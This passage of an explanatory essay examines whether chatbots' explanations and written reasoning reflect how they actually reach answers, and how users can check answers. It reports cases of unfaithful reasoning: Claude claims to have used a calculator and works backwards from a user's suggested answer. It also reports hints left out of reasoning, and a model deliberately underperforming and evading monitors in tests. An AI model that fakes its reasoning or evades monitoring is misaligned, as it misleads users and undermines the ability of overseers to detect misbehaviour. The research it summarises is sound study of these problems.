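Claude's explanation works as a justification, since the schoolbook method does give 95 and a user can check every step, but it doesn't accurately describe what happened inside the model. A correct account might not resemble any explanation a person would give. For example, the feature for adding 6 and 9 also helps Claude complete the year in a citation from volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, since 1959 plus 36 is 1995. When the researchers replaced it with the feature for adding 9 and 9, the year became 1998. If Claude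 modelled its explanation on human ones, it would more likely mention remembering the article.

### Reasoning written before the answer

A chain of thought is more likely to be a real explanation than one written after the answer, because the model can use the written steps as input. But the steps can still misrepresent how the model reached them, as three examples from the same research show.

In the first case, Claude 3.5 Haiku had to find the square root of 0.64 as one step of a problem. In its written reasoning, it worked this out from the square root of 64, and the graph showed the same calculation.

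In the second case, Claude needed the cosine of 23,423, which it can't calculate directly. It wrote that it had used a calculator, although it didn't have one. The graph showed no sign of a real calculation, so the cosine it gave was probably a guess, though the method could have missed something.

The third example used the same cosine, but the user added that they had worked the problem out by hand and got 4. The next step was to multiply the cosine by 5, so Claude internally worked backwards from the user's answer, dividing 4 by 5, and gave the cosine as 0.8. The written reasoning showed a cosine of 0.8 multiplied by 5 to make 4, so Claude appeared to have reached the user's answer independently.

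When the researchers changed the answer the user suggested, Claude's reasoning consistently ended at the new one. The same change did not have this effect on the square root problem, where Claude always found that the root of 64 is 8, despite some second-guessing. This is good evidence that Claude produced the two pieces of reasoning differently, even though they look alike. However, the researchers had picked examples where they already suspected what they would find, and the graphs don't show why Claude attended to the user's answer.

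### Experiments with planted hints

Building a graph for every answer would be impractical, so researchers use a cheaper test of whether written reasoning is faithful, meaning that it reflects what actually produced the answer:

1. Ask a multiple-choice question and record the model's answer, say C.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to a wrong answer, say B.
3. If the model switches to B, count the answer as influenced by the hint.
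4. Check whether the written reasoning acknowledges the hint.

The result is a simple fraction:

faithfulness rate = influenced answers whose reasoning acknowledges the hint / all influenced answers

Chen and other researchers at Anthropic published the best-known results in 2025. According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25 per cent of cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39 per cent. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so longer reasoning was not a sign that a model had disclosed the hint. In a further test, reinforcement learning made models exploit hints more often, but they mentioned doing so less than 2 per cent of the time.

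Young then ran a similar test on 12 open-weight models trained to write out their reasoning. He used 498 questions and six kinds of hint, and found 10,276 influenced answers to judge. The models acknowledged the hint in 69.7 per cent of these, ranging from 39.7 per cent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Larger models were not reliably better. The kind of hint made a large difference:

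| What the hint claims | Acknowledged |
|---|---|
| The model itself chose B in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes the answer is B | 53.9% |
| Data attached to the question lists B as the answer | 69.9% |
| The automatic grading system expects B | 77.7% |
| Someone got B from the answer key without permission | 79.4% |

(The sixth kind of hint only moved the wrong answer to the top of the list. It rarely worked, and Young left it out of these rates.)

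The two hints at the top of the table are most like ordinary chat. Users often give an opinion or refer to something the chatbot wrote earlier, but they rarely paste in a stolen answer key. The average of 69.7 per cent may therefore overstate how well chatbots explain their everyday answers.

The newer figures are also not good evidence of progress since 2025. DeepSeek-R1 appears in both studies, and its rate in Young's was 74.8 per cent, almost twice the earlier figure. Young suggests that his hints were more explicit, that the version of the model may have changed, and that he used a broader definition of acknowledgement.

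The measured rate depends heavily on the definition. For the main results, Young had Claude Sonnet 4 judge whether the reasoning depended on the hint. A second method searched for telltale phrases and sent only the unclear cases to a panel of three other models. For the professor hint, the first method gave a rate of 53.9 per cent and the second gave 97.3. Apparently, the tested models mentioned the professor nearly every time but often didn't present the professor's opinion as a reason for their answer.

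An explanation can also be incomplete without being false. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint, and warns that a model may also mention a hint that had no influence on it. Suppose a professor's opinion prompts a model to look harder at B, and it then finds a good argument for B. If it writes down only the argument, the explanation is incomplete, but the argument may still have led to the answer. A model that is unsure of its answer may also switch to B for reasons unrelated to the hint.

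These objections make the exact percentages doubtful, but they hardly explain why the same model acknowledges some hints far more often than others. Young describes an even larger gap in an experiment by Cornish and Rogers with 445 logic puzzles, where DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6 per cent of harmful hints and less than 2 per cent of helpful ones.

Users who read only the final answer may learn even less than these figures suggest, because it often omits what the reasoning contained. In a rough keyword count, Young found that about 87.5 per cent of the reasoning texts mentioned the hint, but only 28.6 per cent of the final answers did. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, the figures were 93.0 per cent and zero. He interprets this as the models suppressing what they had recognised, but a simpler explanation is that the prompt asked them to select an answer, and a short reply leaves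 out most of the reasoning.

A user who suspects that their opinion swayed an answer can run a small version of this experiment by asking again in a new chat without stating it. Replies vary by chance, so it takes several attempts to learn much, but the comparison doesn't rely on the chatbot's explanation of its answer.

### Reporting a thought

Models have some access to their own internal states. The clearest evidence comes from experiments on the J-space, the small set of internal representations that a model is ready to put into words.

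In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. Just before Claude answered "Soccer", the Jacobian lens, a tool for reading a model's internal activations, showed "Soccer". When the researchers replaced the soccer direction in the activations with an equally strong rugby direction, Claude reported that it had been thinking of rugby. This suggests that Claude's report depended on the representation the lens had read, and that this representation didn't merely mirror a choice made elsewhere in the network.

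The researchers repeated the test with 14 categories, including languages, countries and animals. They swapped in words that had not been among Claude's ten most likely answers, and the new word reached the top five in 88 per cent of trials. Reaching the top five is a looser standard than becoming Claude's actual answer.

As in the two-hop tests, the researchers split a concept's representation into a part inside the J-space and a remainder. This time they got the representation by asking Claude to talk about the concept, recording the activations just before the reply, and subtracting the average for 100 other concepts. The J-space part accounted for only 6 to 7 per cent of the variance, but swapping it put the new word in the top five in 59 per cent of trials. Swapping the remainder at equal strength did so in 5 per cent, and in none when the researchers kept that swap from affecting the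 J-space. Most of what Claude represents about soccer therefore seems not to affect its report directly.

In a second experiment, the researchers told Claude that someone might have implanted a thought in its activations, and asked what it detected. When they added the lightning direction at the user's message, Claude named lightning. It wrote the word where the reply called for the name of the thought, rather than at every opportunity. Claude named most of the concepts they tried.

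The experiment is good evidence that Claude can name what is in the J-space, but weaker evidence that it can tell an implanted thought from one that the question brought up. When the researchers began Claude's reply with a claim to have detected a thought, without implanting one, its most likely next word was "elephant". The lens showed "elephant" while Claude was still processing the question, so even this false report seems to have drawn on something in the J-space.

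Naming a concept is also much easier than explaining where it came from. Claude first settled on soccer, but after the researchers replaced soccer with rugby, it reported rugby as the sport it had thought of. Its report matched the contents of the J-space when it answered, but did not reflect how rugby had got there. A user who asks how a chatbot reached an answer wants to know that history.

### Work that leaves nothing to report

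Much of Claude's processing doesn't pass through the J-space. In one experiment, Claude continued passages that were broken into lines of roughly equal width. It broke its own lines at about the right place, but no numbers appeared in the lens. The researchers applied a swap that would have changed any count in the forties to one in the sixties, and the line breaks didn't move.

They then asked Claude how long a line was. This time numbers appeared in the lens at 20 positions in the text, and Claude answered "46". The same swap changed its answer to "65". The results were similar across 11 passages.

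If a user asked Claude why it broke a line at a certain point, it might well reply with a character count. That answer would be essentially true, because Claude does keep track of line length. But the count would be in the J-space because the user asked, and changing it there would not affect how Claude breaks lines.

Claude's report can even contradict what it is doing. In the experiment with the Spanish passage, the swap made Claude answer "French" when asked which language it was reading. Yet it still wrote in Spanish, and it still detected the change of language when the passage contained a French sentence, so other parts of its processing were using the right language.

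The researchers created this conflict, so it doesn't show how often reports and behaviour diverge in normal use. The J-space accounts for at most a tenth of the variation in the activations, but variation measures how large the differences between activations are, not how important they are, so this doesn't mean that nine tenths of the steps behind an answer are inaccessible. Processing outside the J-space can also produce results that enter it later.

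Claude's more elaborate descriptions of its inner life deserve extra caution. Anthropic reports that when researchers removed the J-space while Claude described what it was like to be itself, the reply became flatter and more mechanical. The same happened when Claude described someone else's experience in an imaginary scene. Claude may therefore be using a general ability to write about anyone's experience, so a vivid description is not good evidence that it has observed its own processing.

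### Written reasoning in late 2026

Companies can also use written reasoning to watch for misbehaviour. They call the reasoning monitorable if a person or another program can tell from it what the model is doing. Monitorability is a looser requirement than faithfulness, because reasoning can omit many influences and still reveal the ones a monitor is looking for.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that the model's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes in its reasoning and is less likely to include incriminating information. In some tests, it deliberately did badly and the monitors failed to detect it. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the company's more detailed system card, which calls the decrease in monitorability "substantial".

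Anthropic has seen a similar ability in its own models. Its system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 lists the model among the best the company has tested at controlling what it writes in its extended thinking, Anthropic's term for written reasoning.

OpenAI's findings come largely from tests in which it told Astra to evade the monitors. Most users never give such an instruction, so the findings don't show that ChatGPT's everyday explanations have become less honest. OpenAI also found no sign that Astra was hiding coded messages in ordinary-looking reasoning, and rated it better aligned than Sol overall. The company infers that evasion may be mostly limited to tasks that need little reasoning.

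The results weaken the common assumption that a consideration missing from the written reasoning played no part in the answer. Even older models can do simple work without writing it down. Claude Sonnet 4.5 calculated 3² − 2 while copying an unrelated sentence about a painting. The lens showed "nine" and then, in deeper layers, "seven", but the model wrote only the sentence about the painting. Across the three Claude models in that study, larger models tended to be better at holding a requested concept in the J-space.

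Newer models may also be harder to test because they more often suspect that they are being tested. Claude Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2, which share an underlying model, expressed this suspicion more often than any other recent Claude model, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Anthropic says this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. A multiple-choice question with a leaked answer key attached could easily raise this suspicion. If a model acknowledges hints partly because it recognises the experiment, its explanations to ordinary users could be less complete than those it gives in tests.

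## What the opacity means for trusting an answer

Suppose a chatbot answers that the Space Needle in Seattle dates from the 1962 World's Fair. A user could have three kinds of grounds for believing it:

- a record, if the chatbot has usually been right about questions like this one
- an explanation, if someone has traced how the model reached the answer and found a sound process
- a source, if something outside the chatbot, such as a history of the fair, confirms the date.

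Because a chatbot's processing is opaque, users mainly lose an explanation of how it reached an answer. This loss is smaller than it sounds, because a model can recall a false fact in much the same way as a true one, so the explanation may not show whether the answer is right. An explanation is most useful when it exposes a bad process, as when researchers found that Claude had worked backwards from a user's suggested answer to get a cosine. Users can't get one by asking the chatbot, since chatbots often describe their own processing wrongly. In practice, users have to rely on records and sources.

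### Reliability without an explanation

Medicine has long relied on treatments that nobody could explain. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without understanding how it worked. Surgeons, by contrast, had a plausible theory for removing as much tissue as possible from patients with breast cancer, but clinical trials eventually showed that the theory was false. The patients would have been better off if their surgeons had asked sooner for evidence that the surgery worked.

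Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, apply this kind of reasoning to medical AI. Their position, computational reliabilism, is that people are justified in believing a system's result if the process behind it gives trustworthy results most of the time. A doctor could therefore trust a program that calculates chemotherapy doses without being able to follow the calculation. The evidence for its reliability would come from:

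- tests against known answers and experimental data
- robustness analysis, which checks whether a result reflects the core of the model or a quirk of how someone built it
- the history of successes and failures with such systems
- the judgement of experts.

Durán and Jongsma also doubt that explanations solve the problem. If a second program explains what the first one did, a doctor still needs a reason to trust the second program, which may be just as opaque. This objection applies more to natural language autoencoders, which sometimes invent details, than to attribution graphs, whose predictions researchers can test on the real model.

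Trusting a result doesn't settle what to do about it. Durán and Jongsma give the example of an algorithm that detects a raised risk of sepsis in a premature baby. Two doctors both trust the result and are trying to be safe, but one gives antibiotics immediately while the other waits for symptoms because the drugs have side effects.

### Why a good record may not be enough

A dose calculator does one job, whereas a chatbot takes questions about anything. Suppose a chatbot is right 98 per cent of the time on common facts and 50 per cent of the time on obscure ones. It would score about 93 per cent on a test where nine in ten questions are about common facts, but a local historian who asks about obscure facts half the time would get right answers only 74 per cent of the time. The historian needs a record of how accurately the chatbot answers questions about local history, and probably nobody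 has compiled one.

A system's track record can also go out of date. *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms* (Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues, 2021), a reply to Durán and Jongsma, describes a hypothetical system that correctly treats living near a toxic factory as a sign of more serious cancer. The factory closes and the risk disappears, but five years later the system is overdiagnosing people who live there. The paper contrasts this with aspirin, which works the same way every year. Chatbots can change within weeks, as the free version of ChatGPT did in October 2026.

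Rudin (2018) adds in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that a model can score well and still have a hidden flaw. She describes a neural network for reading X-rays that had learned to use the word "portable", which appeared on some of the images. The word indicates the type of X-ray machine and is unrelated to what the image shows about the patient. A network like this could do well on images from the hospitals that supplied its training data but fail at a hospital with different equipment, and its wrong answers would look the same as its right ones.

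Rudin also worries that the company that profits from a model isn't necessarily held responsible for its individual predictions. Her main example is COMPAS, a commercial system that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. It needs more than 130 pieces of information about each person. If staff mistype 1 per cent of entries, about 73 per cent of forms will contain at least one mistake (1 − 0.99¹³⁰), and a judge who can't see how the score works is unlikely to notice. The defendant may stay in jail because of the mistake, and the company loses nothing.

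Durán and Jongsma reply that doctors already take responsibility for results from MRI scanners, although few could fully explain how a scanner works. An organisation can likewise be responsible for its chatbot's answers, as the tribunal found in the Air Canada case. Someone at home who asks a chatbot about a rash has no doctor to check the answer, so they have to catch any mistake themselves.

Rudin recommends using models that people can read. Her example has three rules, based on age, sex and earlier offences, and predicts reoffending about as accurately as COMPAS in data from one Florida county. This works because the data consist of a few meaningful columns. Nobody has an equally simple replacement for a chatbot, so her warnings about relying on a record apply to chatbots much better than her solution does.

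### Calibration

A model's record covers many answers, but a user usually wants to know whether one particular answer is right. A confidence level for each answer would help if it were accurate. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 70 per cent of the answers it gives with 70 per cent confidence are correct. The confidence can come from the probabilities the model computes or from a percentage it writes in its reply.

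Here is an invented record of 100 answers:

| Confidence | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60 | 48 | 80% | 15 points |
| 70% | 30 | 21 | 70% | 0 points |
| 40% | 10 | 5 | 50% | 10 points |

The usual summary is the expected calibration error, which averages the gaps and gives more weight to groups with more answers:

ECE = Σ (answers in group / all answers) × |confidence − accuracy|

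For this record, it is 0.6 × 15 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.1 × 10 = 10 percentage points. The model is overconfident in its surest answers and underconfident in its least sure ones. The formula ignores the direction of the gaps, so these errors don't cancel out.

A low calibration error doesn't guarantee that the confidence levels are useful. The model got 74 of the 100 answers right, so if it had given 74 per cent confidence every time, its calibration error would have been zero. But a user couldn't have told from the confidence levels which answers to doubt. Researchers also measure discrimination, often with a score called AUC. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counted as half. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The model in the table scores 0.61, and one that always gave 74 per cent would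 score 0.5.

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) measured both properties in three older models, using the models' internal probabilities as the measure of confidence. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM2 were overconfident on multiple-choice questions, while a small version of GPT-4o was somewhat underconfident on trivia. Their AUC scores were 0.75, 0.75 and 0.78, so the probabilities helped distinguish wrong answers from right ones.

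Whether a newer model answers or declines gives a rough idea of how well it judges its own knowledge. In the Artificial Analysis test, Gemini 4 Carbon was right about 92 per cent of the time when it gave a full answer, compared with about 76 per cent for Claude Fable 5.1. An answer from Carbon was therefore a better sign that the model had the fact. This comparison doesn't measure calibration properly, because it treats confidence as a choice between answering and not answering.

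### What users take from the wording

Users of an ordinary chatbot don't see its probabilities, so they have to judge its confidence from the text. Steyvers and colleagues tested how well 301 participants in the United States could do this. Each participant saw 40 questions, each with a model's answer and explanation, and estimated the chance that each answer was correct. Those who rated trivia answers were told not to look anything up.

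In the first experiment, 122 participants read the models' ordinary explanations. Their ratings separated right answers from wrong ones only slightly better than guessing would, with AUC scores of 0.59 to 0.60. The models' own probabilities scored much higher and separated the answers fairly well, but little of that information reached the reader.

On the multiple-choice questions, participants mostly erred by trusting the models too much. The researchers chose many questions on which the models were unsure, so the models were right only 50 to 63 per cent of the time. People used to better answers might reasonably have expected more, so it is hard to say how overconfident they would be in everyday use. The low AUC scores are harder to dismiss, because they depend on how people ranked the answers, not on how high they rated them.

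In the second experiment, another 179 participants saw explanations that varied in certainty and length. The researchers instructed the models to write that they were sure, somewhat sure or not sure, and to give a long explanation, a short one or none. For GPT-3.5, a typical long explanation had 115 words and a typical short one had 34.

People were sensibly less confident in answers that began "I am not sure". But longer explanations made them more confident without helping them recognise wrong answers. Their average AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with only a statement such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]". That difference is too small to show that long explanations made their judgement worse.

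One of the questions shows how unreliable an explanation may be. A moving cart hits a stationary one and sticks to it, and participants choose what the two carts then have in common. GPT-3.5 correctly answered "velocity". An instruction to sound unsure led it to add, as a reason for doubt, that the carts might be moving in different directions, which is impossible if they are stuck together.

Wording would be more useful if it matched the model's confidence. Steyvers and colleagues simulated this by keeping only the ratings where the two matched, for example when a participant had seen "I am not sure" and the model's probability was low. In this subset, people's ratings were better calibrated and better at separating right answers from wrong ones. No chatbot adjusted its wording during the experiment, so the result suggests that the idea could work but doesn't test a finished product.

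Even accurate wording didn't help participants answer the multiple-choice questions themselves. Across those experiments, they chose the model's answer 82 per cent of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33 per cent of the time, compared with 39 per cent for the model on the same questions. Most participants lacked specialist knowledge, so even when they suspected a mistake, they couldn't correct it without another source.

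Véliz and colleagues call the tendency to overestimate such systems "automation complacency". They wonder whether transparency might reduce it, since doctors who can retrace a recommendation are easier to hold accountable for following it. The results on length suggest that more text alone won't reduce it. But the explanations in those experiments were ordinary model-written justifications, so an accurate account of how the model produced its answer could still help.

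### Finding matching passages in the training text

For an answer from the weights, the training text might seem to be the natural source to check. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, built a tool that searches it for models in the open OLMo series, whose makers publish all their training data. For the largest of these models, the data come to 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens. The tool works on a finished reply:

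1. Find the longest stretches of the reply that appear word for word in the training data.
2. Keep the most distinctive ones, which tend to be long or contain rare words. A reply of 458 tokens would keep 23.
3. Retrieve up to ten documents for each stretch.
4. Merge stretches that overlap and extracts from the same document.
5. Rank the documents by how many words they share with the user's question and the reply, giving more weight to rarer words.

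The search is fast because the researchers sort the data in advance. The index takes the sequence of text starting at each position in the training data and lists these sequences in order, like entries in a dictionary, so all those that begin with "the Space Needle" are next to each other. To find the longest match for part of a reply, the software finds where that part would fall in the list and compares it with the entries on either side. A search that halves the list at each step needs only about 42 steps to search 4.6 trillion entries. The whole process takes about 4.5 seconds for an average reply.

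In one example, an OLMo model wrote that the Space Needle was built for the 1962 World's Fair, and the tool found the same words in the training data. Users can open a matching document and often follow a link to the original web page, which they can judge as a source. A match doesn't show that the claim is true, because training data also contain false statements, and a sentence can be misleading out of context.

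Liu and colleagues warn against treating the documents OLMoTrace finds as causes of the reply or as evidence for it. The model may have learned the fact from other pages with different wording, which the tool would miss. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) found this weakness when testing OLMoTrace on computer code. Changing variable names broke long matches into short fragments that many documents shared, and the true source no longer ranked first.

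Any company with a complete copy of its training data could offer such a tool. ChatGPT's users can't build one because OpenAI hasn't published the model's training data.

### Estimating which passages caused an answer

To find causes, researchers ask how the answer would change if one passage had been missing from training. The direct test is to retrain the model without that passage, which is far too expensive to repeat for millions of them. Influence functions estimate the result from a single trained model:

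influence = ∇L(answer)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(passage)

Each ∇L is a gradient, a list of how much the loss on that text changes with each weight. If the two gradients point in similar directions, training on the passage also made the answer more likely. H describes how sharply the loss curves as the weights change, and its inverse reduces the importance of directions in which the loss curves sharply.

In a model with only two weights, the answer's gradient might be (1, 2) and the gradients of two passages (2, 1) and (2, −1). Without H, the influences are 2 + 2 = 4 and 2 − 2 = 0, so the first passage helped and the second seems to have had no effect. If the loss curves four times as sharply along the first weight as along the second, the first term in each sum shrinks to a quarter of its size. The influences become 2.5 and −1.5, so the second passage now counts against the answer. A real model has billions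 of weights, and its H is far too large to calculate exactly, so the result depends on how researchers approximate it.

Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, applied a version called TrackStar to a model with 8 billion parameters and its 160 billion tokens of training text. They used 5,415 facts, such as the country in which Carleton College is located. They checked whether a retrieved passage stated the fact, and trained the finished model for one more step on the passage to see how much more likely the right answer became.

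Ordinary keyword search was better than TrackStar at finding passages that stated the fact, but worse at finding passages that raised the probability of the answer. Some of the passages that raised the probability didn't contain the fact, but reinforced which names are common or what sort of answer fits the question. This agrees with the additive account of recall, in which part of the score for "Italy" comes from components that favour countries in general. The passages that support an answer can therefore differ from those that helped cause it, although Chang and colleagues found more overlap in larger models.

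Keyword search may have had an unfair advantage in such tests, because a question and the passage that answers it usually share words. *DATE-LM* (2025) removed that advantage by altering the facts consistently in the training data, and the attribution methods then did better than keyword search.

In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) tested more directly whether influence scores pick out the right text. They trained one model on a full collection of text and another on the same collection without the sentences that contained a particular fact or grammatical pattern. If only the first model learned the fact or pattern, the removed sentences were the likely source, and a good influence method should rank them highly. The three methods they tested found relevant sentences on average, but these often lacked the fact or pattern itself. The models were small and of the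 GPT-2 type, so the results may differ for a commercial chatbot.

Asking what would change if one passage were removed also works badly for some facts. Thousands of pages give Paris as the capital of France, and removing any one would change almost nothing, so each has very little influence even though together they taught the model the fact. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) tested attribution methods on invented facts and found that the methods did worse when the training text contained repeated or distracting material. Sindlinger and colleagues also point out that retraining the same model can give different results by chance, which makes it hard to say what the correct influence of one passage is.

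Some developers settle for searching the training data for passages similar in meaning to an answer. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) describes models built to be easier to interpret, but even their tool for tracing training data retrieves passages whose internal representations resemble the output. The paper presents this as a practical substitute for measuring influence and does not claim that the retrieved passages caused the output. That matters little to a user who wants to know whether an answer is true, because a page that states the fact is more useful than one that slightly changed the model's weights.

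### What EU law requires

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation has applied since May 2018. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An automatic refusal of a loan is a typical case. There are exceptions, and related articles require the organisation that makes such a decision to give the person meaningful information about the logic involved.

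These rules cover decisions about people, so they don't entitle someone to an explanation of why ChatGPT got a date wrong. Rudin complained in 2018 that it was unclear whether an explanation had to be accurate, complete or faithful to the model. The EU's later AI Act, which takes effect in stages, adds a right to an explanation of certain decisions made with high-risk systems, but not a general right to an explanation of a chatbot's answers.

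### Matching the check to the answer

Asking the same question several times in new chats is an easy way to detect a guess. If the model is guessing someone's birthday, five attempts will almost certainly produce different answers. Agreement is much weaker evidence that an answer is correct, because a model that gives a particular wrong answer 90 per cent of the time will repeat it in all five attempts about 59 per cent of the time (0.9⁵).

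A source outside the chatbot is therefore the better check when a mistake would matter. The source should be independent of the answer, since a page copied from a chatbot adds no evidence. What to look for depends on how the chatbot produced the answer. If it searched the web, even a simple factual answer should be treated as a summary of a document it fetched.

| Kind of answer | Example | Typical failure | Check that catches it |
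|---|---|---|---|
| Common fact | The head of a large company | The answer is out of date or repeats a popular mistake | Look it up on a recent page from an organisation in a position to know |
| Rare fact | The co-author of an obscure paper | The model fills in a plausible name, date or title | Find the exact detail in the original source, and treat different answers in new chats as a warning |
| Joined facts | The mother of the singer of "Superstition" | The model stops at the singer or makes a likely guess without linking the facts | Ask for each fact separately, check both, and then join them |
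| Summary of a fetched document | An airline's rules on bereavement fares | The summary leaves out a condition, uses an old version or adds something from the weights | Open the document, check its date, and find the passage behind each important claim |
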